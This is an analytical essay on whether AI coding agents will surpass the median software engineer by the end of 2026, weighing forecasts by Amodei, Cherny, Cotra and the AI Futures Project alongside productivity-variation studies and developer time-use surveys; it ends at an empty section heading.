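# Will AI coding systems exceed the median software engineer by the end of 2026? Routine work, architectural work and what each implies

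## The forecast and the argument behind it

AI coding systems are programs that write, change and test software on instructions in ordinary language. One forecast is that they will be better than the median human software engineer, the one in the middle if the whole profession were ranked, by 31 December 2026. As of early December 2026, that is less than four weeks away. The case for the forecast starts from the claim that most software engineering is not very hard. Engineers spend much of their time fixing bugs and writing code that stores and displays records, and AI is good at both. Sceptics answer that engineers also know a great deal about their systems and make difficult decisions about how the parts fit together, and that AI still does this badly.

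### How a coding agent works

Most of the systems in question are coding agents. In a September 2026 talk at the Computer History Museum in California, Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's agent Claude Code, briefly defined an agent as a chatbot that can use tools (Ko, 2026, *Boris Cherny at the Computer History Museum*).

An agent consists of a model and a harness. The model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or run a program on its own. The harness is the ordinary software around the model, which supplies the tools, the standing instructions and any memory the agent has. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model then outputs either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, for example to open a file or run the tests. The harness carries out any tool request, adds the result to the text so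 far, and sends all of it back to the model. This repeats until the model outputs a message that the task is finished, or until the agent hits a limit on time or money.

The repetition sets an agent apart from earlier tools. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes this change in the company's own work. In the chatbot years up to 2025, people asked for short snippets of code and copied the output into a text editor. Coding agents then began to edit files directly, and by mid-2026 they could run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents. Programming suits this way of working because an agent can quickly find out whether a program compiles and passes its tests, and the error message usually contains information it can use in its next attempt.

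How much an agent can do therefore depends on the harness as well as the model. Cherny uses the term "model overhang" for the gap between what a model can do and what the product around it allows. For example, a model may be able to write a whole function or file while the product only offers to complete the next line. The same model can do more, without further training, if it has access to files and a way to run the result. Memory also depends largely on the harness. In a question sent in for the museum event, the computer scientist Donald Knuth asked whether Claude Code remembers its solutions or starts from scratch each time. Cherny answered that saving information is easy but saving the right lesson is hard. In an early version, a user who asked for one blue button could end up with a lasting rule that all buttons should be blue.

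### From ticket to merged change

Suppose a firm that services boilers has an internal web application with a page for each customer. The support staff want to record the best time of day to phone each one, so somebody files a ticket, a short written request in the team's tracking system, asking for a "preferred call time" field that staff can edit. Programmers call this CRUD work, for create, read, update and delete, the four basic operations on a stored record. CRUD code is the core of most business software.

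An engineer hands the ticket to the agent. The agent searches the codebase for a similar field and finds the one for phone numbers, which appears in four places: the database table, the server code that reads and writes customer records, the form on the web page, and the tests. It adds the new field in the same four places, in the same style. It also writes a migration, a script that adds a column to the live table without disturbing existing data. When it runs the tests, two fail because their sample customers have no call time, which the new code requires. The harness feeds the error messages back to the model, which makes the field optional, and the tests pass.

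The agent now opens a pull request, a proposed change that someone reviews before it is merged into the shared codebase. Suppose the colleague who reviews it remembers that a nightly job sends every column of the customer table to an outside billing company, whose software rejects columns it doesn't recognise. The ticket doesn't mention the export, and no test covers it. She asks the agent to leave the new column out of the export, the agent makes the change in a minute or two, and she merges the request.

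Nearly everything in this story is easy for a competent programmer and also easy to describe as a series of steps. The exception is the billing export, which took only one remark to fix but required somebody to know about it.

### What people predicted for 2026

The best-known prediction for the year was a hedged one from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who spoke at Davos in January 2026 alongside Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, which speech-recognition software produced, Amodei said "I don't know" but that "we might be six to 12 months away" from the point where the model is "doing most, maybe all" of what software engineers do "end to end". That last phrase covers all the work from a request to working software, not only typing the code. As evidence, he mentioned engineers at Anthropic who no longer write code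 themselves but let the model write it, then edit the result and do "the things around it".

*AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Amodei told an audience AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year. A second article in Fortune (2026) reported him as saying that software engineers were six to 12 months from being obsolete. Both claims are stronger than "most, maybe all", because if AI does only most of the tasks, somebody still has to do the others, and those may be what the employer is really paying for.

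Counted from late January, Amodei's window runs from July 2026 to January 2027, so it closes a few weeks after the forecast's deadline. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups of forecasters against 18 months of progress and found the leaders of AI companies a little too optimistic. What they expected in six months tended to take six to 18. If Amodei's range is stretched by the same factor, it runs from July 2026 to January 2029. The leaders' record is respectable, but it is not precise enough to settle whether the threshold will be passed by the end of 2026.

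On a podcast in February 2026, Cherny predicted that by the end of the year everyone would be a product manager and everyone would code, and that "the title software engineer is going to start to go away", replaced by "builder" (Munis, 2026, *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’*). He had not edited a line of code by hand since November, but he still checked the code and did not think people could stop overseeing it entirely, especially when many users run the program.

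Three months later, Cherny repeated the prediction but narrowed the claim behind it. He had become known for saying that coding was "solved". In Platformer's interview *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, he said that people took this out of context and that he had meant the kinds of coding he does himself, on fairly new and simple codebases. For customers such as NASA, with very large and complicated codebases, he said coding was not solved and the model still made mistakes. He also said that typing code used to fill perhaps half of his day, and that he spent the rest talking to users, planning, debugging and working out how things function.

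The title "software engineer" has not yet disappeared. Cherny told Platformer in the same interview that his own team was constantly short of good engineers and was hiring as fast as it could. He expected some companies to need fewer engineers and others many more, and he predicted that 100 times as many people as today would write code or use agents to write it. The essay *We are all Product Engineers now* (2026) reports that labour statistics examined in July showed a collapsing market for junior programmers and a growing one for senior programmers. Even if the title does disappear, the cause could be that other people have started coding, which would be little evidence of whether AI is better than the median engineer.

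Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, made the most precise predictions. She published them on 14 January on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, with a deadline of 11:59 pm Pacific time on 31 December 2026. One was about METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI completes successfully half the time. The longest published time horizon was then 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra's median prediction for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of roughly 40 hours.

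This forecast looked wrong within seven weeks. On 5 March, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached a time horizon of about 12 hours. The estimate had a wide 95% confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of tasks hard enough to separate the best models. Of METR's 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least once. Cotra now guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, and doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to check it.

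Cotra's mistake was partly arithmetic, and the footnotes to the Planned Obsolescence post go through it. A quantity that starts at *h* hours and doubles every *d* months reaches *h* × 2^(12/*d*) hours after a year. Starting from five hours, the long-run doubling time of about seven months gives some 16 hours by the end of 2026. The pace since 2024, with a doubling time of about four months, gives 43 hours, and the pace of 2025 alone, with a doubling time of three and a half months, gives 54. Cotra had relied on the slowest of these rates and raised the answer slightly. At the fastest rate, 12 hours in February becomes around 90 hours by late December, close to her revised guess.

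She had also listed ten tasks outside professional software work. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of the five harder ones. On 13 August she reviewed all ten on Planned Obsolescence (2026), with two AI models, Fable and Sol, doing much of the checking.

| Field | About 80% likely | Status, 13 August | About 20% likely | Status, 13 August |
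|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player's win rate in *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding with 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | A coherent four-minute video from one paragraph | Close | A film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
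| Game design | A passable two-hour visual novel from one paragraph | Probably done | A very good original text game or visual novel | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous, but "beaten in spirit" |

Overall, Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had expected, with mathematics far ahead and logistics only about on schedule. She wrote that weak reliability and judgment would really hurt an agent in a real project the size of the wedding. She also acknowledged that she had picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI than most things people do. Much of the evidence about coding also comes from tasks that are easy to specify.

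In January, Cotra also gave a 10% probability that AI research and development would be almost fully automated by the end of the year. Her test was whether the leading company could fire its entire technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed. In March she still thought 10% was about right, and added that even the full automation of software engineering "requires an aggressive read of the evidence". By November, AI research had sped up a great deal. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) interprets a METR investigation of Anthropic as showing that the company had probably crossed its own threshold of "dramatic" acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much. Progress at that pace doesn't mean a company could do without its research staff. The forecast also sets a much lower bar than either full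 automation or the "automated coder" in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), which is an AI that a leading company would give up its human software engineers to keep.

None of the three explicitly predicted that AI would overtake the median engineer. Amodei spoke about the share of engineers' work that a model would do, Cherny about what people will call themselves, and Cotra about test results and the automation of research. Claims like these support the forecast only with a further argument.

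### The argument and the reply

The argument has three premises:

1. Most software engineering is routine. The work is clearly specified, has close precedents, touches few parts of a system, and is quick to check.
2. AI does routine work at least as well as the median engineer.
3. Whoever is better at most of the work is better at the job.

These premises nearly imply that AI is better at the job than the median engineer, but the second premise allows a tie and the third requires a win. Supporters can close the gap by counting speed and price. Cotra notes that agents are much cheaper and more patient than people, so an agent that equals the engineer on quality would still be better if cost counts. The deadline bears on the second premise because what AI can do has changed within months, while the mix of work in the profession changes slowly and whether a job is the sum of its tasks does not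 depend on the year.

Support for the first premise often comes from people who build the tools. Thorsten Ball, a co-founder of the coding-agent company Amp Code, argues in *What I believe about the future of software development* (2026) that in 99% of software it makes no difference whether a human could have written a faster algorithm or picked a better data structure. The 99% is a figure of speech, with no count behind it. The post also gives the other side some support, because Ball expects most bugs to come from people asking for the wrong thing.

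Hassabis gave a reason for the second premise at Davos. He said coding and mathematics are easier to automate than natural science, partly because one can verify the output, whereas a new chemical compound may need a slow experiment. Cherny adds the example of his own product, Claude Code, which by May 2026 had written all of its own code for more than six months.

Supporters of the third premise can draw on Cotra's idea that most big software projects may be "a bunch of few-week tasks in a trenchcoat". Hardly anyone can split an hour of debugging among several people, because each step depends on the one before. A month of work is easier to split, and a project of several years nearly always consists of smaller pieces that different people can take on. If most big software projects are like this, agents that reliably finish 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size, with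 some agents planning and others carrying out the plan. Cotra herself thinks this probably won't work completely. People benefit from an understanding of the whole project that isn't written down in any ticket, and dividing a six-month project into pieces that can be done without that understanding might itself take two months.

The reply to the argument has two parts, one about context and one about architecture.

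Context is what an engineer has to know about a codebase and the organisation around it to change the code safely. The reviewer who remembered the billing export had context that the agent lacked. This is an objection to the second premise, because even on a small, ordinary ticket, an agent can write clean code that passes every test and still do worse than a colleague who has been there for two years. It also weakens the first premise somewhat, since a task may look routine only to someone who already knows what to watch out for. Hassabis lends some support to the objection. In a separate talk at Davos, Kahn reported, he included continuous learning and better long-term memory in his list of what AI lacks, though he was speaking of human-level intelligence in general and not of programming. *We are all Product Engineers now* challenges the second premise more directly. It describes agents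 as very good at writing code but mediocre at reviewing it, testing it, finding and fixing bugs, and running the result. Bug fixing is half of what the forecast counts as routine. Its author expects the weakness to pass, however.

Architecture means the decisions about a system's structure that affect many parts of it and are hard to undo, such as how to divide a large application into services or where to keep the authoritative copy of the customer data. The reply is that these decisions need sustained reasoning, which is also on Hassabis's list, and that AI is weak at them. This mainly challenges the third premise. Architectural work might take up a tenth of an engineer's hours and still determine whether the other nine tenths were worth doing, in which case being better at most of the work does not make AI better at the job. If it takes up much more than a tenth, the first premise is doubtful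 too.

A supporter of the forecast can answer that the median engineer may not make many architectural decisions either, since senior colleagues make them and the comparison is with the middle of the profession. This answer works less well for context, because an engineer of ordinary talent picks up a lot of it just by staying in the job. Even where the objection succeeds, it defeats the argument, which needs all three premises, but not necessarily the forecast. AI could still pass the median engineer by 31 December if it turned out to be good at the hard parts as well.

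## What "exceeding the median engineer" can mean

Two people could agree on every fact about AI coding in December 2026 and still disagree about whether the forecast has come true. The forecast doesn't specify which engineers count, whether to compare single tasks or a whole job, what makes one result better than another, or whether the AI works alone.

### Which engineers

The median depends on who counts as a software engineer, and the profession has no clear boundary. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money on forecasts, one question was whether the United States would employ more software developers in June 2026 than in June 2025. Its notes list job titles among the relevant factors, because the count depends on whether a worker is classified as a developer, a programmer or an engineer.

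Who counts as an engineer matters because changing the definition can move the median without any change in AI. If Cherny's predicted 100-fold growth in people who write code came true and all of them counted as engineers, 99 in every 100 would be newcomers, and the median engineer would probably be someone who had never programmed for a living. AI would then pass the median engineer because the newcomers had lowered the median. To avoid this, the population has to be limited to people who build software as their main job.

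Engineers' skill also varies by employer. A leading AI company can pick its staff, so its median engineer is probably well above the profession's median. Forecasters nevertheless use such companies as the yardstick for many published milestones, because they want to know when AI will speed up AI research.

The comparison also depends on whether the human engineer already knows the codebase. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a late-2025 analysis by the AI safety group Redwood Research, measures the length of an engineering task by how long it takes someone who has the skills but no special context. That is a reasonable way to measure difficulty, but it makes a newcomer the human standard. METR's time horizons may also use a higher human standard for longer tasks. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo noted that, as far as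 he understood, more skilled people had set the human times for those tasks.

### How much programmers differ

The more programmers differ in ability, the more it matters whether the forecast names the median engineer or one in the top quarter. Many programmers believe that the best are ten times as productive as the rest, an idea that goes back to a 1968 study by Sackman, Erikson and Grant. Construx's *Individual Productivity Variation in Software Development*, which defends the "10x" claim, reports that the professionals in the study averaged seven years' experience, and that the ratio between best and worst was about 20 to 1 for initial coding time, over 25 to 1 for debugging time and 5 to 1 for program size.

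*The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading* (Prechelt, 1999) traces the origin of the experiment's most famous number, a 28 to 1 ratio between the slowest and fastest programmers' times. There were only twelve programmers. Six debugged a program at a text terminal, and six handed their work to a computer that returned results after two hours. The groups then swapped and repeated the exercise with another program. The slowest person took 170 hours and the fastest took six, but this comparison mixed people working under the two conditions. Within one condition, the largest ratio was 14 to 1. Three of the twelve had written in assembly language, which is much closer to the machine's instructions than the language the experimenters recommended, and two of those three were the slowest of all. Without them, the ratio falls to 9.5 to 1.

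In an earlier re-analysis, *Programmer variability*, Dickey pointed out that only eight of the twelve already knew the recommended language, and that one group had 4.6 times as much experience working at a shared computer as the other. A column in Communications of the ACM quotes Dickey's conclusion that individual differences could account for a range of only 5 to 1.

Comparing the best with the worst is a poor method even when the data are clean, because the more people take part, the more likely one of them will be extremely slow. Prechelt instead split each group into a faster and a slower half and compared the typical member of each, which means dividing the 75th percentile of working time by the 25th. He applied this measure to 61 experiments or parts of experiments, with 614 participants, and found a typical ratio of about 2 to 1. A 1984 field study by DeMarco and Lister, with 166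 professionals from 35 organisations, found a ratio of 1.9.

*Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022) gives another example, in which several people wrote the same program in Java. The fastest took 3.8 hours and the slowest 63, a ratio of 17, but the ratio between the quartiles is only 2.55. The article also divides the 90th percentile by the median, gets 3.7, and concludes that good programmers are about four times as productive as average ones. But these are hours of work, so a high percentile means a slow programmer, and the 3.7 seems to show how far slow programmers fall behind the median, not how far good ones are ahead of it. Prechelt saw the same pattern in the 1966 data, where the extreme ratios usually came from one very slow person.

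If an engineer at the edge of the fastest quarter is twice as fast as one at the edge of the slowest quarter, and the median lies midway between them in proportional terms, then the faster engineer is √2, or about 1.4, times as fast as the median engineer. That is a small gap by the standards of AI progress. In April 2025, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated from METR's data that AI was already about five times as fast as people on average. On speed alone, an AI that passes the median engineer will soon pass most of the others, so the exact percentile matters less than it seems.

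Most of Prechelt's participants were computer science students, and he warned that working programmers, whose training varies more, might differ more. In most of the experiments, some participants saved time by handing in worse work. Code reviewers took similar amounts of time, and Prechelt thought their differences in ability showed up in the quality of their reviews instead.

More importantly for the forecast, everyone in these experiments got the same task. Jørgensen's *Characteristics and generative mechanisms of software development productivity distributions* also used four data sets of developers solving the same programming tasks. On the job, developers work on different tasks in different organisations. *The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity* (2020) cites a small study by Curtis in which the time one developer took to fix defects varied a lot from task to task, and a claim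 by DeMarco and Lister that organisations differ almost as much as individuals do. Some of what looks like individual ability may therefore come from the task or the workplace.

### Task median and job median

The task median is the middle result when many engineers attempt the same task. The job median is the overall performance, over months, of the engineer in the middle of the profession. An AI can exceed the task median on every task and still fall short of the job median.

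A hypothetical firm has three systems and three engineers, each of whom knows one system well. The table gives invented scores out of ten for the quality of each engineer's work on each system.

| | Billing | Search | Mobile app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Ben | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| Chloe | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Task median | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| AI | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The AI beats the task median on all three systems. But the firm gives billing tickets to Ana, search tickets to Ben and app tickets to Chloe, and the AI loses to each of them on their own system by 5 to 9. Real tasks tend to go to people who know the system, and those people are usually better at them than the median of everyone who might have tried. If Ana leaves, the choice for billing is between the AI at 5 and a colleague at 2, so the AI wins until the colleague has learned the system.

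On RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks from AI development, Lifland and Jurkovic gave the median human score as 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. In spring 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored roughly 0.6 by making several attempts and keeping the best, which was close to the human median for a full day's work. Neither forecaster took this to mean that AI was close to replacing engineers. They listed several abilities it still lacked, including working in codebases of up to 500,000 lines, working without tests supplied by someone else, and handling several projects that depend on each other.

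The two medians also differ because some tasks matter more than others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI beats a randomly chosen engineer on 80% of routine tasks, 50% of intermediate ones and 20% of architectural ones.

| Kind of task | AI's win rate | Weight by number of tasks | Weight by consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 80% | 70% | 30% |
| Intermediate | 50% | 20% | 30% |
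| Architectural | 20% | 10% | 40% |
| Overall win rate | | 68% | 47% |

If every task counts equally, the AI's overall win rate is 0.7 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% + 0.1 × 20% = 68%, which puts it comfortably ahead. If tasks count according to what depends on them, the same AI's win rate is 0.3 × 80% + 0.3 × 50% + 0.4 × 20% = 47%, which puts it slightly behind.

If routine, intermediate and architectural tasks have weights *r*, *i* and *a*, then with these win rates the AI wins more than half the time when 0.8*r* + 0.5*i* + 0.2*a* > 0.5. Because the weights add up to 1, this reduces to *r* > *a*, meaning that routine work counts for more than architectural work. Intermediate tasks don't affect the result because the AI wins exactly half of them. Real win rates won't be this symmetrical, but supporters and sceptics can still agree on how well AI does each kind of task and disagree about the forecast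 because they weight the tasks differently.

No set of weights is obviously correct. Counting tickets gives a corrected spelling mistake the same weight as a database migration. Weighting tasks by their consequences is better in principle, but the weights should reflect the median engineer's own work. If senior colleagues make most of the architectural decisions, 40% is too high. A win rate also leaves out the size of each win or loss, and one migration that destroys customer records could outweigh the benefits of hundreds of quick fixes.

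### What counts as better, and who may help

The 10x debate had a similar problem with the word "productive". The column in Communications of the ACM describes Laurent Bossavit's argument that the question of how much programmers vary "should be dissolved rather than answered", and adds that there is no clear way to measure productivity. Writing more lines of code could count as more productive, but so could doing the same job in fewer lines. A programmer who finishes first may also have left more bugs.

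Whether AI exceeds the median engineer depends heavily on the measure. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated in April 2025 that AI was about 30 times cheaper than people on the median METR task, and perhaps five to ten times cheaper on average. If price and speed were enough, AI would have exceeded the median engineer before anyone made the forecast. It is more sensible to look first at whether the work is correct and whether others can maintain it, and to use speed and cost to separate results of similar quality. Low cost can sometimes improve quality, because an agent can try ten times and keep the version that works, but this requires a reliable way to tell which version works.

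The comparison also depends on reliability, because an employer who can't tell in advance which tasks the AI will fail has to check all of them. METR's long-run trend implied a task length of 16 hours by the end of 2026 at a 50% success rate. Redwood Research calculated in late 2025 that the same trend gave three hours at an 80% success rate. Progress has since outpaced the trend, but the gap between the two figures shows how much the required success rate matters.

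The last choice is about help. Most discussions mix up three comparisons:

- an AI working alone against an engineer without AI
- an AI working alone against an engineer who uses AI
- an engineer who uses AI against one who doesn't

The second comparison is very hard for the AI to win. An engineer with an agent can always pass on the agent's work unchanged, so the pair should do at least as well as the agent alone, unless the engineer makes the work worse or costs more than their contribution is worth. The third comparison measures how useful the tool is. Only the first fits the forecast's wording, but it is becoming artificial because a growing number of engineers work with agents every day.

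An agent working "alone" should still get the help that human engineers get, which includes tickets written by someone else, answers from colleagues and code review. But if a person has to divide the work into small pieces first and repair the results afterwards, that person is doing part of the job.

### The share of code that AI writes

The share of code written by AI is probably the most quoted figure in this debate, but it is a poor measure of whether AI exceeds the median engineer. Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code between June and September 2025, and that it might be writing essentially all of it by about March 2026. Redwood Research judged that the 90% prediction had not come true on time, but its main objection was to the measure. At Anthropic, AI was probably already writing most of the code merged into the shared codebase, yet employees said it sped them up by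 only 20% to 40%.

Both can be true. Suppose an engineer used to spend about half the day typing code, as Cherny did. If an AI wrote every line instantly and the rest of the work took as long as before, the engineer's output would at most double. AI would write all the code, but half the job would remain. It also matters who decides what the code should do, because an engineer can dictate a change in such detail that the AI makes no real decisions, and every line still counts as AI-written.

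Forecasters increasingly prefer to estimate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In their August 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues cited surveys of Anthropic employees that gave an uplift of 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 in April 2026, but they suspected that employees overestimate it. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 for August. He treated a METR study that found 1.04 to 1.2 as close to a lower bound, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

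### Replacing one engineer

Manifold's *Will the first AI model that saturates Humanity's Last Exam be employable* is about whether the first model to score 75 or more on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, will be able to replace a software engineer at one company, ZeroPath. The creator decides the answer based on whether using the model that way would save time and money. The example tasks are ordinary tickets, such as fixing an error from the monitoring system, moving a data store to another cloud provider or letting users cancel a scan.

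The creator also allowed a "yes" if the firm gets the same amount done with fewer people, and later defined "fewer" as 80% of the original team. That is a much lower bar. If four people can do the work of five, each of them is 25% more productive, which is the speed-up that the median respondent in Anthropic's survey reported in September 2025. One trader correctly objected that employing an AI as an engineer and saving an engineer's worth of work are "two very different things". The trader wrote that a car could replace an engineer by the second standard, because it saves a team of eight people a total of eight hours a day compared with walking or taking the bus. Even so, the market stood at 81%, and the creator expected to resolve it as "yes".

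Manifold's *Benchmark Gap #9* uses a stricter standard, that nobody hires humans as software engineers. The few people who bet on it gave a 45% chance that this will take more than ten years from when AI beats the hardest software engineering benchmarks of 2025. AI could pass the median engineer long before firms stop hiring, since they might still want the better half of the profession, or people to direct the agents.

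### Superhuman coders and automated coders

The most carefully defined milestones come from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario "AI 2027". In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic defined a superhuman coder as a system that does the coding involved in AI research 30 times as fast as an AI company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers, using only 5% of its computing power. The definition doesn't include choosing which experiments to run.

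In December 2025 the group switched to a less demanding milestone, the automated coder, which doesn't require a 30-fold speed-up. An AI qualifies if a leading AI company could remove all its human coders, devote 5% of its computing power to the AI, and have the project move as fast as it would with the human coders and no AI. This makes precise the idea that a company would rather lose its engineers than its AI.

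The forecast dates have moved both earlier and later. The table shows the median dates of Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, by which each gave the milestone a 50% chance of having arrived.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
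| August 2026 | Automated coder | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The first change was larger than the difference in dates, because the new milestone was easier and the forecasters still expected it later. They had concluded that partly automated research would speed up progress less than they first thought. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought both medians forward, mainly because time horizons were doubling faster than the group had assumed and because Kokotajlo was impressed by Claude Opus 4.6.

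In August the group added a method based on coding uplift. It subtracts one from the uplift, which leaves the part that AI adds, and assumes that this part doubles at a steady rate. In Kokotajlo's estimates, it starts at 1 and doubles every five months. He puts an automated coder at an uplift of about 20, so the part that AI adds has to reach 19. That takes about 4.25 doublings (log₂ 19), or 21 months, which gives a date around May 2028.

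By November this looked too slow. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, after METR's investigation of Anthropic, that AI had already made overall AI progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher, which can replace a company's whole research staff, to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. By the group's definition, such a system must also be an automated coder, so they expected that milestone by 2027 too. Their individual methods gave dates for the AI researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028.

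All these dates fall after 31 December 2026, but that doesn't refute the forecast, because an AI could be better than the median engineer without being an automated coder. An automated coder has to do everything that the coders at a leading AI company do, including the hardest parts, with no human coder to step in. Reaching that milestone would also be weak evidence of how well an agent would do at a bank or a hospital, where it would have to learn different systems.

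It is hard to say when a system meets even a careful definition. A reader of the April update objected that no company faces the choice between firing the engineers and giving up the AI. One of the forecasters acknowledged the weakness but replied that the alternatives had all seemed worse. Kokotajlo and Lifland agreed on the definition and were looking at the same benchmark, but at that point Kokotajlo thought an automated coder would need a time horizon of about one year at an 80% success rate, and Lifland thought it would need one of 125 years.

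### Four precise readings

Of the four readings below, the job reading best fits the forecast's wording, because a software engineer is a person with a job. The other three are easier to test, and people often mean one of them when they say that AI has or hasn't passed the median engineer. In the first three, the engineer is a working professional who doesn't use AI. Correctness and maintainability matter most, and speed and cost only break ties.

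1. Task reading: on a clearly specified task in an unfamiliar codebase, an agent working alone does better than at least half of the engineers who have the right skills.
2. Ticket reading: on the normal run of tickets in a real organisation, an agent working alone does better than an engineer of median ability who already knows the system.
3. Job reading: over several months, an agent with an employee's access and no more supervision than an employee gets does the whole job better than the median engineer, with each part of the work weighted by its consequences.
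4. Staffing reading: a team that uses agents produces the same software, to the same standard, with fewer engineers than it would need without them.

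## How much of software engineering is routine

In the earlier weighting example, routine tasks made up 70% of the work by task count and 30% by consequence, and that difference decided whether the AI came out ahead. Neither figure came from data. Measuring the real shares requires defining routine work and then choosing whether to count lines of code, tickets, hours or value.

### Four properties of routine work

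In the argument for the forecast, routine work is specified, similar to earlier work, confined to a few parts of the system and quick to check. The "preferred call time" change seemed to fit, but it also involved the billing export, so it touched more of the system than the ticket suggested.

A lot of work has some of these properties and lacks others.

| Task | Specified | Precedented | Local | Quick to check |
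|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a simple field to a customer page | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Make a route-planning calculation ten times faster | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rename a field that forty programs use | Yes | Yes | No | Mostly |
| Build a form for claiming a tax relief | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Find out why one customer in 10,000 pays twice | Partly | No | Unknown until solved | No |

A tax form is ordinary CRUD code that displays fields and stores what people enter. But someone has to decide whether a person who moved abroad mid-year is eligible to make a claim, and a wrong answer may go unnoticed until the tax authority rejects it.

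The repair for the double payment may be a single line that checks whether a payment went through before trying again. Working that out could take days, because the fault appears only when the network is slow. The change history would then show only a small edit, which makes the work look more routine than it was. Supporters of the forecast count CRUD code and bug fixes as routine, but these two examples, one of each, are not.

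Test sets for coding agents can hide the difference between routine and architectural work. The 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified come from real open-source projects, and according to SWE-bench, human reviewers checked that each had a clear description, correct tests and enough information to solve it. Working engineers receive bug reports that haven't been screened this way. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, called the set one of the best public tests of coding agents but said it was limited by its focus on simple bug fixes in familiar projects.

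### How developers spend the day

*Today was a Good Day* (Meyer, Barr and colleagues) analysed 5,971 responses from Microsoft developers about how they had divided their time among 15 activities. *Satisfaction and Performance of Software Developers during Enforced Work from Home* (2021) asked 192 software engineers about the same activities during the lockdowns of spring 2020. *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 484 Microsoft developers in India and the United States in mid-2024, using its own list of 16 activities.

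All three relied on what people remembered. For *The Work Life of Developers*, Meyer, Barton and colleagues instead installed monitoring software on the computers of 20 developers at four companies. It logged the active program every ten seconds, for an average of 11 workdays per person.

| Activity | Microsoft, before the pandemic | Lockdown sample, April 2020 | Microsoft, 2024 | Monitored computers |
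|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 17% | 18% | 11% | 21% |
| Fixing bugs or debugging | 14% | 10% | 9% | 0.4% |
| Code review | 5% | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| Meetings, email and similar | 25% | 16% | 12% | 24% |

In all four studies, coding takes about a fifth of the time or less. An older *Global Code Time Report*, based on data from code editors, put it at under an hour a day.

The estimates in the row on bugs depend heavily on the method. Microsoft developers said they spent 14% of a typical day fixing bugs, but the monitoring software recorded a debugger, a tool for stepping through a running program, in use only 0.4% of the time. The figures are compatible because fixing a bug also involves reading and editing code, which the software logged as coding. The software also couldn't record what people did in remote-desktop windows, which took up 12% of their time, so the true share of coding may be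 higher than 21%.

The 2024 figures also need care. Only 8% of the developers who received the survey completed it, and Microsoft was pushing its staff to do security work at the time. The percentages also seem to be medians, which don't have to add up to 100%.

Numbers like these show that coding takes up a minority of the working day, but most of the job could still be routine, because a lot of what developers do apart from coding is routine too. That weakens an argument sceptics often make against the forecast, that being good at writing code can't make AI good at the job. Kumar and colleagues asked which tasks people would most like to see automated and got 242 answers. Documentation came up 82 times, setting up and maintaining the software on a developer's own machine 66 times, writing and maintaining tests 60 times, and keeping track of tasks 47 times. Debugging came up only 15 times.

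In the same survey, developers spent about 6% of the week architecting and designing new systems, and wanted to spend 15%. The 6% is probably too low, because some architectural decisions happen in meetings and code reviews, but it suggests that the median engineer does not spend most of the week on architectural work, which helps the case for the forecast.

A more basic problem is that time-use studies record the type of activity but not its difficulty. An hour of "coding" could go into a contact form or the double-payment bug. Participants in the monitoring study regularly typed in what they were working on, but many wrote only "coding" or "emails", and very few named a particular bug.

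### Time spent understanding code

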